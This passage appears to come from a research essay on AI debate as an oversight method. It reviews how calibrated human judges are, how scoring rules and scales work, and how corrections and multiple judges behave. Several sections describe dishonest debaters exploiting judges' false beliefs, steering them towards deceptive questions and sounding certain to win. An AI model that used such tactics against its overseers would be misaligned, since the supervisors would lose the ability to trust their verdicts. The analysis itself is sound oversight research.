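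In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to each judge one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on a scientific or technical subject, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject, for instance that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In one debate, the dishonest side exploited this belief by arguing that the United States could not have banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s because there was nothing to ban.

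Of the 92 people in the main debate experiment, 41% chose the right answer before the debate and 58% did afterwards. Consultancy left accuracy at around 50% but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. When judges discussed a debate in small groups, their average confidence also rose, from 66 to 71, while their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

Carro and colleagues then pooled verdicts from their debate and discussion experiments to see whether the confident ones were more reliable. Accuracy was 61% for all verdicts, 74% for those given with confidence of at least 75, and 75% for those with at least 85. They give no separate figure for 95 or more. Judging by the number of participants, fewer than 100 verdicts can have reached 85, so although 25% of those were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 35%.

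### How scoring rules and scales affected the answers

In the debates about stories, each judge received the score

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. The screen showed her what she would score if either answer turned out to be correct. A leaderboard ranked judges by their average score, but they earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored.

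A judge does best under this rule by stating what she believes. The table shows the scores of a judge who is right 88% of the time, before the deduction for extra rounds.

| Probability she states | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −0.18 | −3.06 | −0.53 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.58 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −0.81 |
| 99.9% | −0.001 | −9.97 | −1.20 |

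If a judge is right 88% of the time, stating 95% instead of 88% lowers her average score about as much as asking for one more round, and stating 99% lowers it more than five times as much. Stating 99.9% would bring her average below −1, the score for always saying 50%. This scoring rule penalizes exaggeration near the top of the scale much more severely than the prize scheme Sun and colleagues used in their quiz. Judges also learned the correct answer after every debate, but they were still wrong on 12% of the verdicts to which they gave at least 95%.

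A judge who ended a debate 100% certain of the wrong answer would have lost infinitely many points. The published average scores are finite, so it seems that no judge did this. In the quizzes, by contrast, people said they were certain of many answers that were wrong.

The deduction for extra rounds was meant to save time, but it may have encouraged judges to stop too soon. It was only 0.05 points per round, while a round that settled the question would add 0.29 points for a calibrated judge at 95%. The researchers suspect that the time and effort of another round discouraged judges more than the deduction did.

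Overconfidence also lowered the judges' scores. In human debates they averaged about −0.8 before the deduction. They would have averaged −0.63 if they had stated 84% confidence, their overall accuracy, every time.

The result was similar in the COVID-19 debates, measured by Brier score. This is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. For comparison, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21.

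Part of this poor result may come from the scale. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and Carro et al. labelled 0 "not at all confident" and 100 "extremely confident". A rating of 30 makes no sense as a probability when there are only two answers, because a judge who gave one answer a 30% chance of being right would choose the other. Similarly, a judge who chooses 85 may just mean "very confident". The 25% error rate among these verdicts therefore doesn't measure calibration exactly, although anyone who relied on them would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

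### From whole questions to single steps

An error rate of 12% would be far too high for most proofs about debate, which assume that the human never misjudges a leaf question. But the judges in these experiments read a whole exchange and chose between two final answers, so none of the experiments measured errors on single steps.

The accuracy of such choices is weak evidence of how often a judge errs on a single step, because it also depends on how she combines the steps. If each answer depends on twenty independent steps and one mistake makes it wrong, a judge who answers 84% of questions correctly errs on only 0.9% of steps. If she instead goes with the majority of five independent reasons, she can misjudge about 30% of them and still reach 84%. Lucky guesses between the two answers make the per-step error even harder to infer.

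A judge can also assess every statement correctly and still choose the wrong answer because she never saw the decisive evidence. Judges in the debates about stories could be sure that marked quotations came from the text, but they still made mistakes when the honest debater failed to quote the decisive passage or when they misread what a genuine quotation implied. In a recursive debate, a similar omission might lead the debaters to the wrong leaf question, which the judge could then answer correctly.

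These experiments also hardly tested how often a dishonest debater could steer the judge towards questions she is likely to get wrong. The researchers assigned the answers that debaters had to defend, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average performance, not the worst case. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* similarly notes that its human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would have fooled the judges more often.

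## Can better questions, training or correction make extreme judgments reliable?

Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of the verdicts she gives with at least 95% confidence, as in the debates about science-fiction stories. She can close the gap between her confidence and her accuracy by stating lower probabilities or by being right more often. Lower probabilities help a patient or an investor who relies on them, but they don't help a debate in which the judge only answers yes or no, because the rules don't use her confidence. Most of the remedies that psychologists have tested change the stated probabilities much more than the answers.

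### Other ways of asking

A scale in whole percentages can't express chances between 0% and 1%. The "1 in N" format can express arbitrarily small chances, but people find it hard to use. In one comparison, 207 people (veterans and their relatives, and university staff and students) estimated the chances of six events on four different scales, and did so again about two weeks later. The "1 in N" scale did worst on every measure. People's answers on it agreed less with their own direct ranking of the events, changed more between sessions, and were more often missing or invalid.

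Drawing a magnifying glass over the first percent of a line from 0% to 100% improved at least one estimate. The scale under the glass is logarithmic, so there is as much room between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 0.01% and 0.1%. The median answer for the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and about 1 in 100,000 on the magnified line. The true chance is far below 1 in 100, so the second answer is closer. But the researchers mainly tested whether people's answers matched their own ranking, and on that test the magnified line did no better than the ordinary ones.

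The magnifying glass may also lower answers that should stay high. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, gave 463 students either a standard scale or the magnified one. Students with the magnified scale gave lower estimates for both unlikely and likely events, unless they had also received the risks as numbers. Patients with high blood pressure also gave lower estimates on the magnified scale for their risk of a heart attack or stroke, though neither is a remote danger for them. This conflicts with the earlier comparison, where the glass made no difference to estimates for likely events such as catching a cold. If Gurmankin and colleagues are right, the scale corrects people who overestimate a risk but misleads those who don't.

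Even the choice between percentages and counts changes people's estimates. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, asked British adults to estimate how likely five fictional people were to die if they caught the virus. Estimates were highest when people typed a percentage, lower when they typed a number out of 100, and lowest when they typed a number out of 1,000. Arithmetic cannot explain the difference between the first two formats, because a percentage is a number out of 100.

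In a second experiment, people rated risks on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". They rated the same risk highest when it was written as "1 in N". For risks of 1% or more, the average rating was about 30 points out of 100 higher with "1 in N" than with a percentage, and about 13 points higher with "out of 1,000". The results of both experiments would make sense if people focus on the count and partly ignore the total. Ten deaths in 1,000 would then feel worse than 1%, and someone who wants to express mild worry would choose a smaller number out of 1,000. Freeman and colleagues did not compare the estimates with actual death rates, so the experiment cannot show which format was the most accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament survey has the same limitation, although a new format and a list of rare events changed the public's answers by almost six orders of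 magnitude.

Comparisons with familiar risks have a mixed record. Freeman and colleagues showed people a fictional test result on its own, next to the risk from flu, or next to the risks of people of other ages. People rated the result on its own slightly easier to use, but the difference could have been due to chance. They found descriptions of other people's risks more helpful than a list of unrelated dangers. These readers only had to understand a number that somebody else had calculated. Comparisons may help more when people have to produce the number themselves. Karger's interviewer, for example, used the risk of lightning to improve her guess about bee stings, but that was a single demonstration. *Estimating everyday risk*, which measured people's sense of danger in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), leaves open whether training or feedback would improve that sense.

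Another proposal is to have respondents first choose an order of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000", and then narrow it down. The closest test comes from the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, asked people for their chance of catching the disease and of dying from it if they did. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% received a second question with finer options in that range. Fewer people then said 0%, and the revised answers predicted their attitudes and reported behaviour better than the first ones.

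The finer answers therefore contained information about what people believed, though those beliefs may have been inaccurate. The public's median answer on human extinction was 5%, and someone who writes that when she means "very unlikely" is never asked the second question. Showing people what their answers imply would catch some of these cases. A person who puts the risk from all pandemics at 1% and from natural ones at 0.8% may not realize that she has attributed four-fifths of the total to natural pandemics. She can correct this inconsistency and still be wrong about both numbers by a factor of a thousand.

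### Training and second thoughts

In the 1980 quiz, people with earlier training in calibration claimed certainty less often than untrained people and were wrong less often when they did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that people can learn to reserve "100%" for answers that are more likely to be right. An explanation alone is not enough, since the 20-minute lecture in the 1977 experiments made little difference at the top of the scale.

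Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) review calibration training in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*. Most programmes combine expert instruction with feedback on each person's record, often over several sessions. Telling people after each question whether they were right does not improve their calibration, and neither does paying them by a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Trainers often need 100 or more answers from one person before they can give useful feedback.

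A hundred answers are far too few to check whether someone's extreme probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a trainee gives 99% to ten of her first hundred answers. She has a 90% chance of getting all ten right if she is calibrated, and still has a 60% chance if she is wrong five times as often as she claims. In either case, she will usually see a perfect score and appear to be doing well.

Choosing good forecasters may improve judgments more than training does. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, a summary of the Good Judgment Project, lists training among the main reasons for the project's success but puts selecting the best forecasters first. The top 2% scored 30% to 40% better than the average of all participants. These figures cover forecasts at all probabilities, so they don't show how much either training or selection helped near 0% and 100%.

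People can also question their own answers. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence in experiments by Walters and colleagues. A debate adds an opponent who is motivated to find good objections. The judges of the story debates heard from such an opponent before every verdict and were still overconfident when they stated 95% confidence.

Objections also have a drawback, because a skilled opponent can raise one against any step, true or false. If the judge becomes less sure of true and false steps by the same amount, her calibration improves but she can't tell them apart any better. If she has to answer yes or no, she may also start rejecting true steps.

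### Learning from a cautious machine

In their own experiment, Hegeman and colleagues tried a cheaper form of training. They asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Each novice first studied 40 examples. They then judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each, and another 100, seeing an AI system's prediction after each. In the final test of 180 pictures, they saw neither the answers nor the AI's predictions.

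The system was right about 94% of the time in every condition, but three groups saw its output in different forms. The first saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because its designers had trained it on the averaged judgments of skilled people. The second saw corrected probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

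Only the cautious version improved people's calibration. Before they saw the AI, almost half of all answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. That share fell below 40% in the group with the cautious version and hardly changed in the other two. Accuracy was around 70% at first and rose by three or four points in all three groups.

Hegeman and colleagues describe calibration with a line on the log-odds scale. Its slope is 1 for a calibrated person and lower for someone whose answers are too extreme. In the cautious group, the average slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. The table shows the truth rates these slopes imply, ignoring a small general tendency to underestimate the number of blasts.

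| Stated probability | True, with slope 0.29 | True, with slope 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 77% |
| 99% | 79% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 88% | 98% |

The improvement is large, but a person who says 99.9% after the training would still be wrong about 20 times as often as she claims. The bottom row is also the least certain, because the slope describes answers across the whole scale, and errors near the end of the scale may follow a different curve.

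The participants seem to have copied the machine's general level of confidence and lowered all their answers together. They did not learn which cells were hard. If they had, they would have become less sure of the hard cells and stayed sure of the easy ones, and their answers would have separated blasts from other cells better than the other groups' answers did. Hegeman and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The test took place in the same session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

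People who move towards a machine's confidence can become worse calibrated. Hegeman and colleagues cite an experiment in which working with an AI system had this effect on initially overconfident people. In Sun and colleagues' quiz, seeing a language model's confidence raised people's own confidence more than their accuracy. Machines in a debate are rewarded for winning, so they will learn to sound certain if that helps them win more often.

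### Paying for accuracy

Hegeman and colleagues gave each participant a chance of winning $4, equal to 1 minus the average squared difference between her stated probabilities and the outcomes. This rule rewards honesty, but very weakly near the ends of the scale. Suppose that an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The expected squared error is

- for a report of 0: 0.001 × 1² + 0.999 × 0² = 0.001000
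- for a report of 0.001: 0.001 × 0.999² + 0.999 × 0.001² = 0.000999

If every question were like this, someone who wrote "impossible" each time would lower her chance of the bonus by one in a million, which would cost her an average of 0.0004 cents. The bonus would have to be $10,000 for the right answer to be worth a cent more than the wrong one.

The worse of two forecasts can receive the better squared score. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) gives an example in which the true chance is 1 in 1,000, one forecaster says 0 and another says 1 in 400. The second forecast is two and a half times the true chance, but the first rules out something that will eventually happen. The first still gets the better squared score, because 0 is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is. Jewson recommends a logarithmic score instead.

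Such a score deters people from writing 0% or 100% because the penalty for being wrong is infinite, but it does much less to separate small probabilities from even smaller ones. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, someone who says 1 in 10,000 loses an average of 0.002 points under the logarithmic score used in the story debates. Judges in those debates lost 0.05 points for another round of debate, 25 times as much. The person who says 1 in 10,000 would also score slightly better than an honest forecaster on 999 questions out of 1,000, so experience would encourage her until the rare event happened. No scoring rule can avoid this, because the events that would reveal her error are rare.

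### Correcting the number afterwards

If training mainly teaches people to lower all their answers, a statistician can do the same without them. The simplest correction is a cap, under which she treats every report above 95%, say, as 95%. A finer one replaces each stated probability with the share of such answers that turned out to be true. When there are too few answers at each level to count, she can fit a curve. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use the formula

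log(c/(1 − c)) = γ log(x/(1 − x)) + log δ

where x is the stated probability and c the corrected one. The slope γ moves all answers towards 50% or away from it, and δ shifts them all up or down. With a δ of 1 and a γ of 0.29, the formula gives the middle column of the table on blood cells. It cannot correct a report of 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, so those answers need a cap or a count of their own.

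The data constrain such a curve poorly at its ends. Guthrie and Franck test their method on forecasts of ice hockey games. Requiring a 99% probability that the corrected forecasts are calibrated keeps them between 26% and 78%. Relaxing the requirement to 95% lets them range from 10% to 91%. An analyst could justify either set with the same game results, but the two sets would lead to very different bets.

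Correction also does not make the answers more accurate. If a judge is right on 88% of the steps she calls nearly certain, capping her probabilities at 88% makes them match her accuracy on those steps. But twenty independent steps at 88% have only an 8% chance of all being right, so a system that used the corrected probabilities would reject every twenty-step argument, including the sound ones.

The correction fails altogether if an opponent can change the mix of questions. In the 1977 data, people who gave odds of 50:1 or more were wrong on about 74% of deceptive items and about 8.5% of the others. Suppose a designer tests a judge who has these error rates, and one in twenty of her confident answers in the test concerns a deceptive item. He finds that 88% of her confident answers are true, so he treats "50:1 or more" as 88% from then on. In later debates, a dishonest debater steers towards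 deceptive items.

| Deceptive items among her confident answers | Corrected probability | Actual truth rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88% | 92% |
| 5% | 88% | 88% |
| 25% | 88% | 75% |
| 50% | 88% | 59% |
| all | 88% | 26% |

The same judge reports her confidence in the same way throughout. In the last row, her near-certainty is evidence that the claim is false. The designer could fit a new correction to questions the debater has chosen, but it would be valid only for that debater. Further training would teach the system to find other weaknesses, and the designer would have to measure the truth rate again on questions whose answers he knows.

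### Checking an error rate

Each of these remedies needs to be tested, and the same arithmetic applies to all of them. If a judge has a chance e of being wrong on each of n independent questions, her chance of making no errors is about exp(−ne), as with the steps of a long argument. This falls to 5% when ne is about 3. After n correct answers and no errors, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that her error rate is below 3/n, and any error would raise that limit.

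| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Answers needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 | Answers needed to show less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 6.3 million |

At one minute per question, 3,000 answers take 50 hours and three million take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A good judge can also fail the shorter test by bad luck. Someone who errs once in 10,000 questions, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000.

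The questions have to be independent as well as numerous. If a tester asks the judge 100 questions 30 times each, the 3,000 answers give him a good estimate of how often she slips at random. But if she misunderstands certain questions every time, he has only 100 chances to discover it, so the limit on that kind of error is 3%. A limit from randomly chosen questions also doesn't apply to questions that a debater picks to fool her.

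The answer key needs to be more reliable than the judge. Suppose the key is wrong on 1% of questions and the judge on 0.1%. In 3,000 questions they will disagree about 33 times, and the judge will be wrong in only three of those cases. Even a perfect judge would appear to make 30 errors. By the debaters' own ratings, the key in the story experiments was wrong on more than 1% of questions.

Experts can quickly review every disagreement between the judge and the answer key because there are few, but they will miss the questions that both got wrong in the same way. If whoever wrote the key also believed that potatoes come from Ireland, the judge's mistake would count as correct. Hegeman and colleagues used blood-cell pictures that three specialists had classified unanimously. Unanimity makes errors in the key less likely, but it may also favour easy cells, on which a judge's error rate is lower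 than it would be in a hospital. Mathematics allows cleaner tests, because a tester can take a proof that a computer has verified, alter one step, and know exactly where the flaw is.

Even a judge who understands every question will sometimes misread a word or press the wrong button. The few available figures for such slips come from other kinds of work, and range from Ord and colleagues' guess of 1 in 1,000 for simple calculations to 1% or 2% for drug doses in hospitals. It isn't clear which task is more like judging a leaf question. If the judge slips once in 1,000 answers, she will make about 30 slips in the 30,000 answers needed to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, so she will fail that test however much she knows.

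Answering every question twice, with a third reading to settle any differences, would reduce the error rate to about three in a million if the readings were independent. But people tend to repeat their mistakes. If the judge repeats a slip one time in ten, she will be wrong both times on 1 question in 10,000, and there will be no third reading because her answers agree.

### Asking less of each judge

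A designer can also obtain a probability near one by combining yes-or-no answers from several judges, even if none of them is close to certain or states a probability. Suppose that each judge is right 85% of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Each vote by which "yes" leads then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A lead of four votes gives odds of about 1,000:1, which is a probability of about 0.999.

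Shared errors limit how reliable the judges' combined judgment can be. The table compares fully independent judges with the same judges when 1% of the questions mislead all of them.

| Judges | Majority wrong, errors independent | Majority wrong, 1% of questions mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 21 | 0.007% | 1.0% |

Adding judges can make the majority as reliable as anyone wants if the judges' errors are independent, but with the misleading questions the error rate never falls below 1%, however many judges there are.

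Unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence when some questions mislead everyone. Suppose five judges, each right 85% of the time, all agree. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are about 5,800:1. If 1% of questions mislead everyone, the odds are only 44:1. With 21 judges, the odds fall to about 3:1, because they would all agree on only about 3% of ordinary questions but on all of the misleading ones. Real misconceptions are rarely shared by everyone, so the effect would usually be smaller. But a designer who treats unanimity as near-certainty makes the same mistake as a person who trusts her own feeling of certainty.

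Adding judges therefore helps most when they know different things and are prone to different errors. A chemist and a lawyer are less likely to share a misconception than two chemists. Copies of one AI model trained to imitate a single judge help least, because they are likely to share any systematic errors the model learned from her.

An argument can also be structured to require less of the judge, and stability formalizes this idea. Suppose a debater offers three separate arguments for a conclusion, each with twenty steps. The judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps and misses 15% of false ones. She accepts an argument only if she accepts every step. If the conclusion is true, all the steps are sound, and if it is false, each argument contains one false step.

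| Rule for accepting the conclusion | True conclusion rejected | False conclusion accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A single argument has to pass | 18% | 12% |
| At least one of three has to pass | 0.6% | 33% |
| At least two of three have to pass | 9% | 4% |

If the judge accepts a conclusion when any one of three arguments succeeds, her mistakes are less likely to defeat an honest debater, but a dishonest one gets three chances to deceive her. Requiring two of the three to succeed makes both errors less likely than if she judged a single argument. The figures are correct only if her mistakes about the three arguments are independent, and a dishonest debater would try to base all three on the same false premise, preferably one the judge already believes.
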